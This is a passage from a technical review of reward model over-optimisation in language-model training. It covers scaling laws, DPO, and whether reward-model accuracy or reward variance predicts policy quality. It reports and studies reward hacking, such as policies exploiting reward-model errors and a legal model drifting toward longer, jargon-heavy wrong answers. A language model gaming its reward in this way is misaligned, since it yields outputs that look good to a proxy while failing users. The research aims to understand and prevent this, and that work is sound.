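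The formula also suggests how much it would help to collect new labels and retrain the reward model during training. Splitting training into $k$ equal rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score, if the constants stay the same and the rounds' distances sum to $d$. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

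Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) later reproduced the basic pattern with open models instead of OpenAI's, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They also found it after flipping 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

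$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

In a simplified model, the responses' true rewards are independent Gaussian draws, and the best of $m$ responses is about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the average. $M$ comparisons can give information about at most $2M$ responses, so a KL budget much larger than $\log M$ can't add to the gain in true reward, but it gives the policy more room to exploit errors in the learned reward model.

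They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well in all ten settings, with $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99, while gains proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse. With the smallest proxies, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ increases by only 40%. The experiments selected or re-weighted responses from a fixed pool and didn't train a policy.

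*Better Call Reward* (October 2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO against a proxy reward that had almost no correlation with accuracy. On 320 held-out questions, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on only 4, while its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. In a smaller test on 84 questions, accuracy had already dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, when the logged KL divergence was only about 0.007.

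### Does direct preference optimisation remove the problem?

If the trouble comes from training a policy against a separate reward model, one solution is to do without the separate model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, so that it gives the reward in terms of $\rho(y)$, the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy:

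$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\rho(y) + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

Putting this "implicit reward" into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels the constant, and the policy can then train directly on the preference pairs:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_c)}{\rho(y_r)}\right)$$

The two answers about ice were equally likely at the start. With $\beta=0.5$, a policy that gives answer A 83% of the time has an implicit reward gap of 0.8 and a loss of 0.37, the same gap and loss as the reward model that scored the answers 1.2 and 0.4.

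Lambert and Calandra conclude that DPO reduces the mismatch between the reward model and the policy because it trains them as one. Choosing preference data and evaluating the result remain problems, and the two parts become harder to study separately. Another problem is that the loss is still a likelihood on a fixed set of old responses, while users see the new policy's responses.

The experiments support this concern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$, and measured the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues'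 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. With loose KL limits, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. IPO and the largest models over-optimised less. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's ranking accuracy predicted the win rate well.

Rafailov and colleagues explain that preference pairs leave the probabilities of other responses almost unconstrained. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, with one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. If the original policy made those two equally likely, any policy that keeps them equally likely minimises the DPO loss. It could give each of them 50%, or give each 1% and the third response 98%, even though the data contain no votes on the third. An ordinary reward model trained on these votes would also have no information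 about the third response. But the policy would then be trained separately, with a KL penalty on the responses it writes, whereas DPO fits the policy directly to the votes, with a loss that doesn't penalise this shift to the third response.

An implicit reward model can also generalise worse than an explicit one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, using the same data, loss and language model for both. The implicit model relied more on superficial token-level cues, so it often did worse when the wording changed, and sometimes also on data similar to its training data.

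*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), however, proves that either DPO or ordinary RLHF can perform better, depending on whether the policy class is too limited to represent the optimal policy or the reward model class is too limited to represent the true reward. Its small-scale experiments on language models support this.

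## Does a reward model's accuracy predict how good the trained language model will be?

Training a language model against every candidate reward model is expensive, so developers usually choose a reward model by its ranking accuracy on a benchmark. Accuracy helps rule out very inaccurate reward models, which produce bad language models, but it is a poor guide to which of the reasonably accurate reward models will produce the best language model. It is usually a better guide when the reward model only has to pick the best of several responses than when a language model trains on its scores.

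### The first measurements

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse language model. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older and fairly small language model, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Their reward models judged relevance, factuality or completeness, and had trained for between 2 and 5,730 steps. On all three tasks, the best language models came from reward models of moderate accuracy.

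This is weak evidence. The ground truth was a set of three other reward models, which were hardly more accurate than the best ones under test:

| Task | Accuracy of the reward models tested | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The most accurate reward model in such a comparison could also fail to produce the best policy by chance. If ten reward models were equally good for training, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only one time in ten. Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models cause the policy to overfit, but a reward model that is wrong about a quarter of the time is not very accurate. They also note that they used only one dataset and one reward-model design.

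Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, set up a cleaner test. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the gold one while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. The policy was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, optimised with either best-of-$n$ or PPO without a KL penalty. For each pair they computed how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

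$$\frac{J_G(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J_G(\pi_0)}{J_G(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J_G(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J_G$ is a policy's average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies are optimised against the proxy and the gold model, respectively.

Accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, had a rank correlation with this quantity of 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for PPO. The study also ranked the nine policies and averaged 1 divided by the rank of the most accurate proxy's policy. Always picking the best policy would score 1, and picking at random would score about 0.31. Picking by accuracy scored 0.63 for best-of-$n$ and 0.52 for PPO.

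Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak because reward models with similar accuracy could lead to policies of quite different quality. Their experiment probably overstates how well accuracy predicts policy quality, because the ten reward models share a base model and differ mainly in the amount of random noise in their labels. Reward models from different developers also have different systematic biases.

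### A test with human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, judged trained language models by human votes. They trained a separate copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model with each of nine popular reward models. The starting model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. They then used DPO to train each copy to prefer the response its reward model scored highest to a randomly chosen one. They put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

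The starting model had an Arena score of 1,178, and the trained models ranged from 1,172 to 1,216. The best model's 38-point lead corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons with the starting model. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error. The lowest-scoring model was trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters.

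Plain pairwise accuracy on other votes from the same website predicted these scores best, with a correlation of 0.77. Giving more weight to the kinds of prompt on which a reward model was least accurate raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model can exploit any area where the reward model is weak during training. How well a reward model ranked 20 language models overall had almost no correlation with the scores.

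With only nine reward models, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures on many types of prompt, so the best measure will look somewhat better than it really is. All the training responses came from the starting model, so the reward models never scored the new policy's responses. The experiment is therefore closer to best-of-$n$ than to PPO, and Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require different properties in a reward model.

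### Similar policies from very different benchmark scores

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, and compared reward models' scores on it with their performance in both uses. On most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response from four, so random guessing scores 25%. The prompts cover factuality, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers.

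The best-of-$n$ test covered 113 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model trained only to imitate good examples, wrote 16 responses to each question from seven standard test sets, and each reward model picked one response per question. A reward model's average result across the test sets had a correlation of 0.87 with its benchmark score.

They then used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, and averaged each trained model's scores on nine tasks. The language model's average before PPO was 54.1.

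| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu models | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first group, benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but the results after PPO differ by only 1.2. The reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine produced the best policy. The last group has the highest benchmark scores and the best results with best-of-16 sampling, but its policies after PPO are barely better than the starting model.

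Such results have three plausible explanations, and more than one can be true. The benchmark may test accuracy on responses that don't matter for training, further gains in accuracy may not help once it is high enough, or accuracy may not measure something that training depends on.

### Accuracy on the wrong responses

A reward model can rank a benchmark's pairs well and still misjudge the responses that the policy writes during training.

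How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the trained language model can depend heavily on the benchmark used to measure that accuracy. The clearest evidence comes from *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They used each of 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with GRPO, then tested the trained models on questions about different cultures and languages. The reward models' accuracy on a general benchmark translated into many languages explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained models' results. Their accuracy on a new benchmark about the cultures themselves explained more than 60% (a correlation of nearly 0.8).

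In the Arena experiment, accuracy on human votes also predicted the outcome fairly well, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with it. This may be partly because Frick and colleagues chose nine reward models that all did well on RewardBench, so their scores varied too little to be a useful predictor.

Wen and colleagues tested reward models on responses from the language model that would be trained, but this didn't reliably make accuracy a better predictor. Switching from the original benchmark responses to the policy's own raised the rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO and lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-$n$.

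The quality of the responses mattered more than which model had written them. The most informative pairs had a middling response and a poor one for best-of-$n$, and a very good response and a middling one for PPO. This makes sense because PPO moves the policy further, so later in training the reward model mostly has to tell good responses apart. A test on the starting model's typical output contains few pairs of good responses.

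The correlation also depends on which prompts are used to measure accuracy. With best-of-$n$, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, while accuracy on the other types of prompt had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34. With PPO, even the correlation between accuracy and results on mathematics was only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt influence one another during PPO training.

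They also tried five responses per prompt instead of two, which raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to at most 0.69. When they held the number of human comparisons fixed, the extra responses had no significant benefit for PPO.

Benchmarks for personal preferences face the same problem. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built 2,830 pairs in which both answers are good in general but only one meets the needs of the particular user. They tested six reward models with best-of-16 and PPO on a language model with half a billion parameters. A larger language model, which had a list of what each user wanted, judged the results. The rank correlations with benchmark accuracy were:

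| Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Earlier benchmark, PRISM data | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Earlier benchmark, Chatbot Arena data | 0.09 | 0.03 |

This is much too weak to show that accuracy on the benchmark reliably predicts how a reward model will steer a policy, although *Personalized RewardBench* presents it as proof. A random ordering of six reward models would reach a correlation of 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The least accurate of the six also produced the second-best policy with both methods. Knowing each reward model's accuracy to within about 3 percentage points, which the paper emphasises, doesn't make up for having only six models.

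### Accuracy that is already high enough

Improvements in accuracy may also bring smaller and smaller gains. A simple model shows why. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are Gaussian, as Wen and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the score and the true reward, the ranking accuracy is

$$p = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

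Best-of-$n$ then achieves a share $\rho$ of the improvement it would achieve by selecting on the true reward. Solving for $\rho$ gives this share as $\sin\big(\pi(p-\tfrac12)\big)$:

| Ranking accuracy | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

Going from 60% to 70% accuracy adds 0.28 to the share, but going from 80% to 90% adds only 0.14.

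Malik and colleagues' PPO results level off much more sharply as accuracy rises. Across all twelve Tulu-based reward models in the first two groups, the correlation between the benchmark score and the result after PPO is 0.88. Excluding the three poor models, it falls to −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with only nine models. Accuracy distinguished the poor reward models from the decent ones but was no use for ranking the decent ones.

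One possible reason is that something other than reward model accuracy limited the trained models. A version of Tulu trained with DPO on preference data that most of the nine reward models also used scored 60.3, so about 60 may be the highest score this language model can reach on these tasks with these data. Similarly, in the quadrotor experiments, the number of successful flights barely changed as the dynamics models became more accurate.

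For each reward model, the researchers reported the best checkpoint across several training settings, which may also hide differences. If one reward model led to severe over-optimisation late in training and another didn't, their best checkpoints could still look the same. Developers can avoid the late collapse in the same way if they can test many checkpoints against reliable benchmarks, but not if they rely on the reward model's own score.

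In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) suggest another reason why different reward models can lead to similar policies. They trained 20 copies of a small language model on different automatically computed rewards, such as readability and variety of vocabulary, then measured how training changed the log-probability of each response. These changes varied along only about half as many independent directions as the rewards did.

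Another experiment combined five policies to predict the result of training with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Each of the five had been trained with a smaller reward model from the same family. The combination matched the gain in reward of the policy trained with the large reward model, and it behaved more like that policy than a second policy trained with the large reward model did. Each of the five policies also achieved most of the gain on its own.

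If training can move a policy in only a few directions, two reward models that disagree about many responses may still push it the same way. This could explain the flat results, but the evidence doesn't show that it does. Hamidieh and colleagues didn't measure the reward models' accuracy, and their language policies had only 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. When they used policies trained with reward models from other developers, the prediction recovered less of the gain.

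### What accuracy leaves out

Neither of these explanations fits the reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 responses from the language model before PPO training, yet training with them barely improved that model.

Malik and colleagues attribute this to the language models the reward models were built on. A reward model inherits much of its behaviour from its starting language model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT descend from the same base model, but different developers then trained them differently. In a separate test on 977 prompts, reward models tended to rank text from their own model family slightly higher than other reward models did.

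Weakening the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't close the gap, and the gap wasn't specific to one benchmark. On the original RewardBench, the three Llama-based reward models scored about 89 to 90%, compared with 76 to 86% for the nine Tulu-based ones. The researchers advise developers to apply the highest-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model of the same lineage as their policy, rather than download that reward model.

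The experiment doesn't show why the origin matters. Since the Llama-based reward models did well with best-of-16, their poor results with PPO must come from something that PPO does and best-of-16 doesn't. They may become unreliable once the policy moves away from its original responses. The experiment included only three such reward models, all from one family, so we don't know how general the effect is. The two Tulu-based reward models trained on other prompts produced policies between the two extremes, which suggests that a mismatch in the training data also does harm.

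The same gap between selection and training appears in other experiments where there is no difference in origin. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares several ways of training a 3-billion-parameter reward model, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. Three of the reward models did about equally well with best-of-$n$. But when they were used to train a 1-billion-parameter policy with PPO, two of the three soon led to reward hacking and a falling score from the ground-truth model.

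Wen and colleagues also found in their experiments that the same accuracy can lead to different amounts of over-optimisation, although in their simple Gaussian model it always leads to the same amount. With one gold reward model, the gold score hardly fell even under strong best-of-$n$ selection, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy. Independent noise would not produce this fall, so the proxies probably had systematic errors that selection could exploit.

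Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the difference between two scores. Best-of-2 would choose the same answer about ice whether the scores were 1.2 and 0.4 or 0.41 and 0.40. But with a simple policy-gradient method, the advantages would shrink from ±0.8 to ±0.01, so the policy would change much more slowly. Reward variance can therefore matter in addition to accuracy.

Accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, even though some errors do more damage than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that versions of accuracy that account for the harm of each error predict training results better, but their correlations with those results stay below 0.4 and are sometimes negative.

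### Choosing a response and training a policy

Best-of-$n$ requires fairly little of a reward model because it uses only the order of the scores and chooses among responses that the original language model wrote. With 16 responses, the KL divergence from the original model is about 1.8, regardless of their scores. PPO also uses the sizes of the scores and keeps changing the policy, so an error that raises the score of an unusual response can make that response common.

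Among the nine decent Tulu-based reward models, benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.71 with the best-of-16 results and −0.26 with the PPO results. Without the weakest of the nine, the first correlation falls to 0.35. So even for best-of-$n$, accuracy is much better at identifying weak reward models than at ordering the good ones. The correlation of 0.87 across all 113 reward models is high partly because their scores vary widely.

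Accuracy does not always predict best-of-$n$ results better than reinforcement learning results. Zhang and colleagues found a strong relationship between accuracy and results for GRPO, a policy-gradient method, when the benchmark matched the task. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the correlation was slightly higher for PPO than for best-of-16, but neither figure is reliable because each is based on only six reward models.

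Running best-of-$n$ on the real task is a more direct way to choose a reward model for training than using a benchmark. In *Personalized RewardBench*, best-of-16 ranked the six reward models in almost the same order as PPO did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But this test would have misled Malik and colleagues, whose Llama-based reward models came first with best-of-16 but produced some of the worst policies. A short training run would take more compute, but it would also test the reward model on responses that the policy learns to write.

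Accuracy still matters. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained three poor reward models on flipped preferences. The one that scored 22%, close to guessing, left the policy's score almost unchanged, at 54.2. The one that scored 6% usually rated a wrong response above the correct one, and training with it lowered the policy's score to 38.0, even though the researchers reported the best checkpoint. They conclude that a good accuracy score is necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

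Even a reward model with better-than-chance accuracy can make a policy worse if nothing limits how far training moves the policy. *Personalized RewardBench* trained six policies using PPO without a KL penalty, and two scored lower on average than the untrained model. One of those two was trained with a reward model that had ranked about two thirds of the benchmark pairs correctly. Another policy improved from 0.15 to 0.36 on lifestyle questions but fell from 0.14 to 0.02 on questions about society.

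## Which errors of a reward model matter to the policy trained on it?

A value-aware loss does not penalize errors in a dynamics model that leave predicted values unchanged. The equivalent for a reward model is to weight each scoring error by its effect on the policy. Ranking accuracy instead counts all misordered pairs equally.

Recent work suggests that a reward model's error does the most harm when it raises a poor response's score above the policy's average, and the policy already produces such responses or starts to during training. Training can also be very slow when the reward model gives responses nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them correctly.

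### Scores that are too close together

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give either of two answers. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both put the better answer first, so both are perfectly accurate. They differ in reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores of the policy's own responses are:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

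where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses to the prompt. The variance is 0.0001 for the first reward model and 0.25 for the second. If the policy has a separate parameter for each answer and there is no KL penalty, the gradient is proportional to the gap between the scores. Training with the scores 0.51 and 0.49 then takes 50 times as long to reach any given probability of the better answer. A KL penalty also limits how far the policy gets. With $\beta=0.05$, the best policy gives the better answer 60% of the time with the close scores and almost always with the scores 1 and 0.

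Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that training follows the exact gradient in very small steps. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is then at least proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and the average is over the training prompts. The constant depends on the KL penalty, the length of the responses and the network. The bound applies to the ground-truth reward as well as the proxy, since a policy that hardly moves can't improve by either measure. Earlier work had shown that low reward variance makes the gradient small. The new proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts.

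This bound is loose in the two-answer example, where it grows by a factor of about 14 rather than 50. For policies with a separate parameter for every response, the proof gives a bound that grows as the inverse square root of the variance, which matches the example.

For these simpler policies, Razin and colleagues also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast. The inaccurate model gives a high score to a single good response and low scores, in the wrong order, to all the others. With 1,000 possible responses, it would rank at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. It works only because the response it favours happens to be good, so although the theorem shows that accuracy isn't enough, it doesn't show that inaccurate reward models are usually useful.

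The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, as the policy and a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by multiplying the ground truth's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves the order of the responses to every prompt.

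| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

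Training with the compressed scores raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, a learned proxy worked better than the ground truth. With longer training, the gains from the proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse. Training with the accurate reward models also reached a given ground-truth reward at a smaller KL divergence.

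After one epoch, the gain in ground-truth reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. But these figures come from only six reward models, one of which was built to have low reward variance. In four further versions of the experiment, with a smaller policy and other changes, the correlation with reward variance was only 0.26 to 0.41. An average of accuracy and reward variance usually correlated more strongly with the gain, at 0.94 in the main experiment and 0.29 to 0.89 in the others.

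The results from the five trained reward models also don't distinguish between the two explanations, because the models' reward variance and their accuracy on the policy's responses decrease together. The evidence that variance itself matters comes mainly from the compressed scores and the ground truth.

### What normalising the scores changes

Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the reward variance by 100 without adding any information, so reward models need a common scale before we can compare their variances. Razin and colleagues subtracted each reward model's mean score and divided by its standard deviation, both computed over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. This applies the same shift and scaling to every prompt, so prompts whose scores are compressed stay that way relative to the others.

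After subtracting the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt, GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 then become +1 and −1, just as scores of 1 and 0 do. This should restore the lost signal on prompts where the scores are compressed but still in the correct order. Razin and colleagues tested the compressed scores only with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, so their experiment doesn't show that an accurate but flat reward model is a problem for GRPO.

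Normalising within a group has limits, however. If all the sampled responses score the same, their advantages are zero on any scale. If a gap of 0.02 is mostly noise, normalising makes the noise look like a strong preference. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues multiplied all rewards by a constant, and the trends didn't change. They note that scaling up the rewards also scales up the noise in gradients estimated from samples.

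### Different policies need different reward models

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Two reward models might each give a high score to a different good response and the same low score to everything else. A policy learns quickly from a reward model if it sometimes writes the high-scoring response, but very slowly if it almost never does, because nearly all its responses then get the same score. Razin and colleagues use this construction to prove that the better reward model for one starting policy can be the worse one for another, even if both policies start with the same expected reward. Normalising rewards within a group of sampled responses doesn't help here, because most groups contain no differences to enlarge.

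They also trained several language models with four public reward models. The last four rows give the gain in ground-truth reward:

| | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench score | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
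| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |

Three different reward models each came first for at least one of the four policies, though the top two for Pythia 1B were too close to separate. The best reward model also varied between policies in a repeat of the test with GRPO. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all four policies, and training on it raised its own score the most. But it was the least accurate on the policies' responses, and little of that rise carried over to the ground truth.

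### Mediocre responses that attract the policy

High reward variance at the start doesn't guarantee fast progress either. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses a policy that chooses among a few responses to a single prompt, and again assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Each response has a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that logit. In the simplest case, where raising one response's logit has no direct effect on the others, the logit changes at the rate

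$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

A response therefore gains more when it is already common, and loses when its score is below the policy's average $\bar r$.

In the paper's simulations, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1. The table shows how fast the logits change at the start of one simulation, with the true rewards and with a reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response −1:

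| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Rate with the true rewards | Rate with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad one | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the policy's average reward is 0, and the mediocre response's logit rises eight times as fast as the best one's, so the probability of the best response falls at first. Once the policy produces the mediocre response almost every time, its average reward is close to 0.8. The best response then has an advantage of only 0.2 and a very small probability, so progress nearly stops. With the error, the average reward is −0.9 and only the best response scores above it, so the probability of the best response rises from the start.

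The paper proves that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If the best response starts with probability $p$, getting close to the best possible reward takes time at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$ with the true rewards, but at most proportional to $p^{-1}$ when the rewards contain the error.

The guaranteed relative advantage is modest, since $p$ would have to shrink by a factor of $10^{13}$ for the ratio of these two times to grow tenfold. With the rewards above, the theorem also applies only when $p$ is below about one in a million. The simulations are better evidence that the problem can arise in less extreme cases, because they show a delay when $p$ is between 5% and 15%.

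In this example, reward variance at the start would have been a misleading predictor of training speed. It is 0.82 with the true rewards and 0.19 with the error, but training is slower with the true rewards because their variance collapses later in training, as the policy settles on one response.

The paper sorts errors by their effect on how quickly the ground-truth reward rises:

| Effect | Error in the reward model |
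|---|---|
| Harmful | A poor response scores higher than the best one |
| Harmful | A likely but poor response scores below the best one and above the policy's average |
| Usually benign | A response has the wrong score, but one below the policy's average |
| Benign | A response that the policy almost never writes has the wrong score |
| Beneficial | A mediocre response, more likely than the best one, has a low score |

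An exception to the third row is the best response itself, since a score below average pushes its probability down.

These categories are less clear-cut for real language models, where raising the probability of one response usually raises that of similar ones. The paper proves that a mediocre response needn't slow the policy's progress toward the best response if the two are similar. If they are very similar, the policy may even reach the best response only if the mediocre one is rewarded. If making each response more likely moves the policy's parameters in opposite directions, the delay is longer and the policy may never reach the best response.

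### Counting only the harmful misrankings

Harm-aware accuracy turns part of this classification into a measure. It counts a pair with preferred response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$ as correct if

$$r(x,y_r) < \max\big\{r(x,y_c),\; \bar r(x)\big\}$$

where the average score $\bar r(x)$ comes from 10 responses sampled from the starting policy. Suppose a reward model scores the wrong answer about ice 0.4 and the right one 0.3. This is an error by ordinary accuracy. But if the policy's average score is 0.6, training will tend to make both answers less likely, and harm-aware accuracy doesn't count the pair against the reward model.

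To test the measure, the researchers used each of 13 reward models to train four language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, ranging from 1 to 3 billion parameters. ArmoRM again served as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in ground-truth reward better than ordinary accuracy, and choosing a reward model by harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain. Giving more weight to pairs of responses that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

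No correlation reached 0.4, though. In the published results for individual reward models, the rank correlation rises from about 0.14 to 0.29 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from −0.21 to −0.18 for OLMo. With 13 reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.55 for us to confidently distinguish it from zero. The improvement reappeared with another dataset, another ground truth and a GPT model as judge, which makes it more credible, but the measure is still a poor way to choose a reward model.

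Accuracy and harm-aware accuracy can both fail to predict how a reward model will affect a policy. The small reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, about average for the 13, and its harm-aware accuracy was about 85% for both policies. It produced the largest gain of any reward model for OLMo, at 0.281, but lowered the ground-truth reward of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 1.945. Each of the other 12 raised the Llama model's reward by 0.35 to 0.46.

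Pairs from RewardBench 2 predicted the results considerably worse than pairs built on the training prompts. The paper suggests that better versions of accuracy may not be enough, because rankings contain only coarse information about the true reward and benchmarks often leave out the prompts and responses that matter.

### When partial credit slows learning

Training can also favor mediocre responses when a program can check the answer. Suppose a response must satisfy two constraints, one of which is to start with a verb. A designer can give 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, or give 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. If the goal is a fully correct response, partial credit gives a mediocre score to an inadequate response that the policy is likely to produce.

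The experiments trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO under each scheme. When one constraint was much easier for the starting policy than the other, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could lead it to learn both. When the starting policy was about equally likely to satisfy either constraint, both schemes tended to work. Tests with Llama and OLMo models gave similar results.

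Rewarding only full success is also risky. In the setting where it did better, it worked in only about half of the runs, and in the rest the policy learned neither constraint. It works only if the policy samples a fully correct response often enough. If one response in 1,000 satisfies both constraints, only about 9% of groups of 96 responses, the group size used for Qwen, would contain one. In the other groups, partial credit would still reward responses that satisfy one constraint more than those that satisfy none. Partial credit therefore provides more reward variance, but it may draw the policy toward half-correct answers.

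The outcome also depended on which constraints were paired. For some pairs, the policy learned both constraints under partial credit even though their starting probabilities were very different, while rewarding only full success failed. The paper cites work by Sun and colleagues in which fully correct answers were extremely rare, and starting with partial credit before switching to full-success rewards worked better than rewarding only full success throughout.

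### Errors among the best responses

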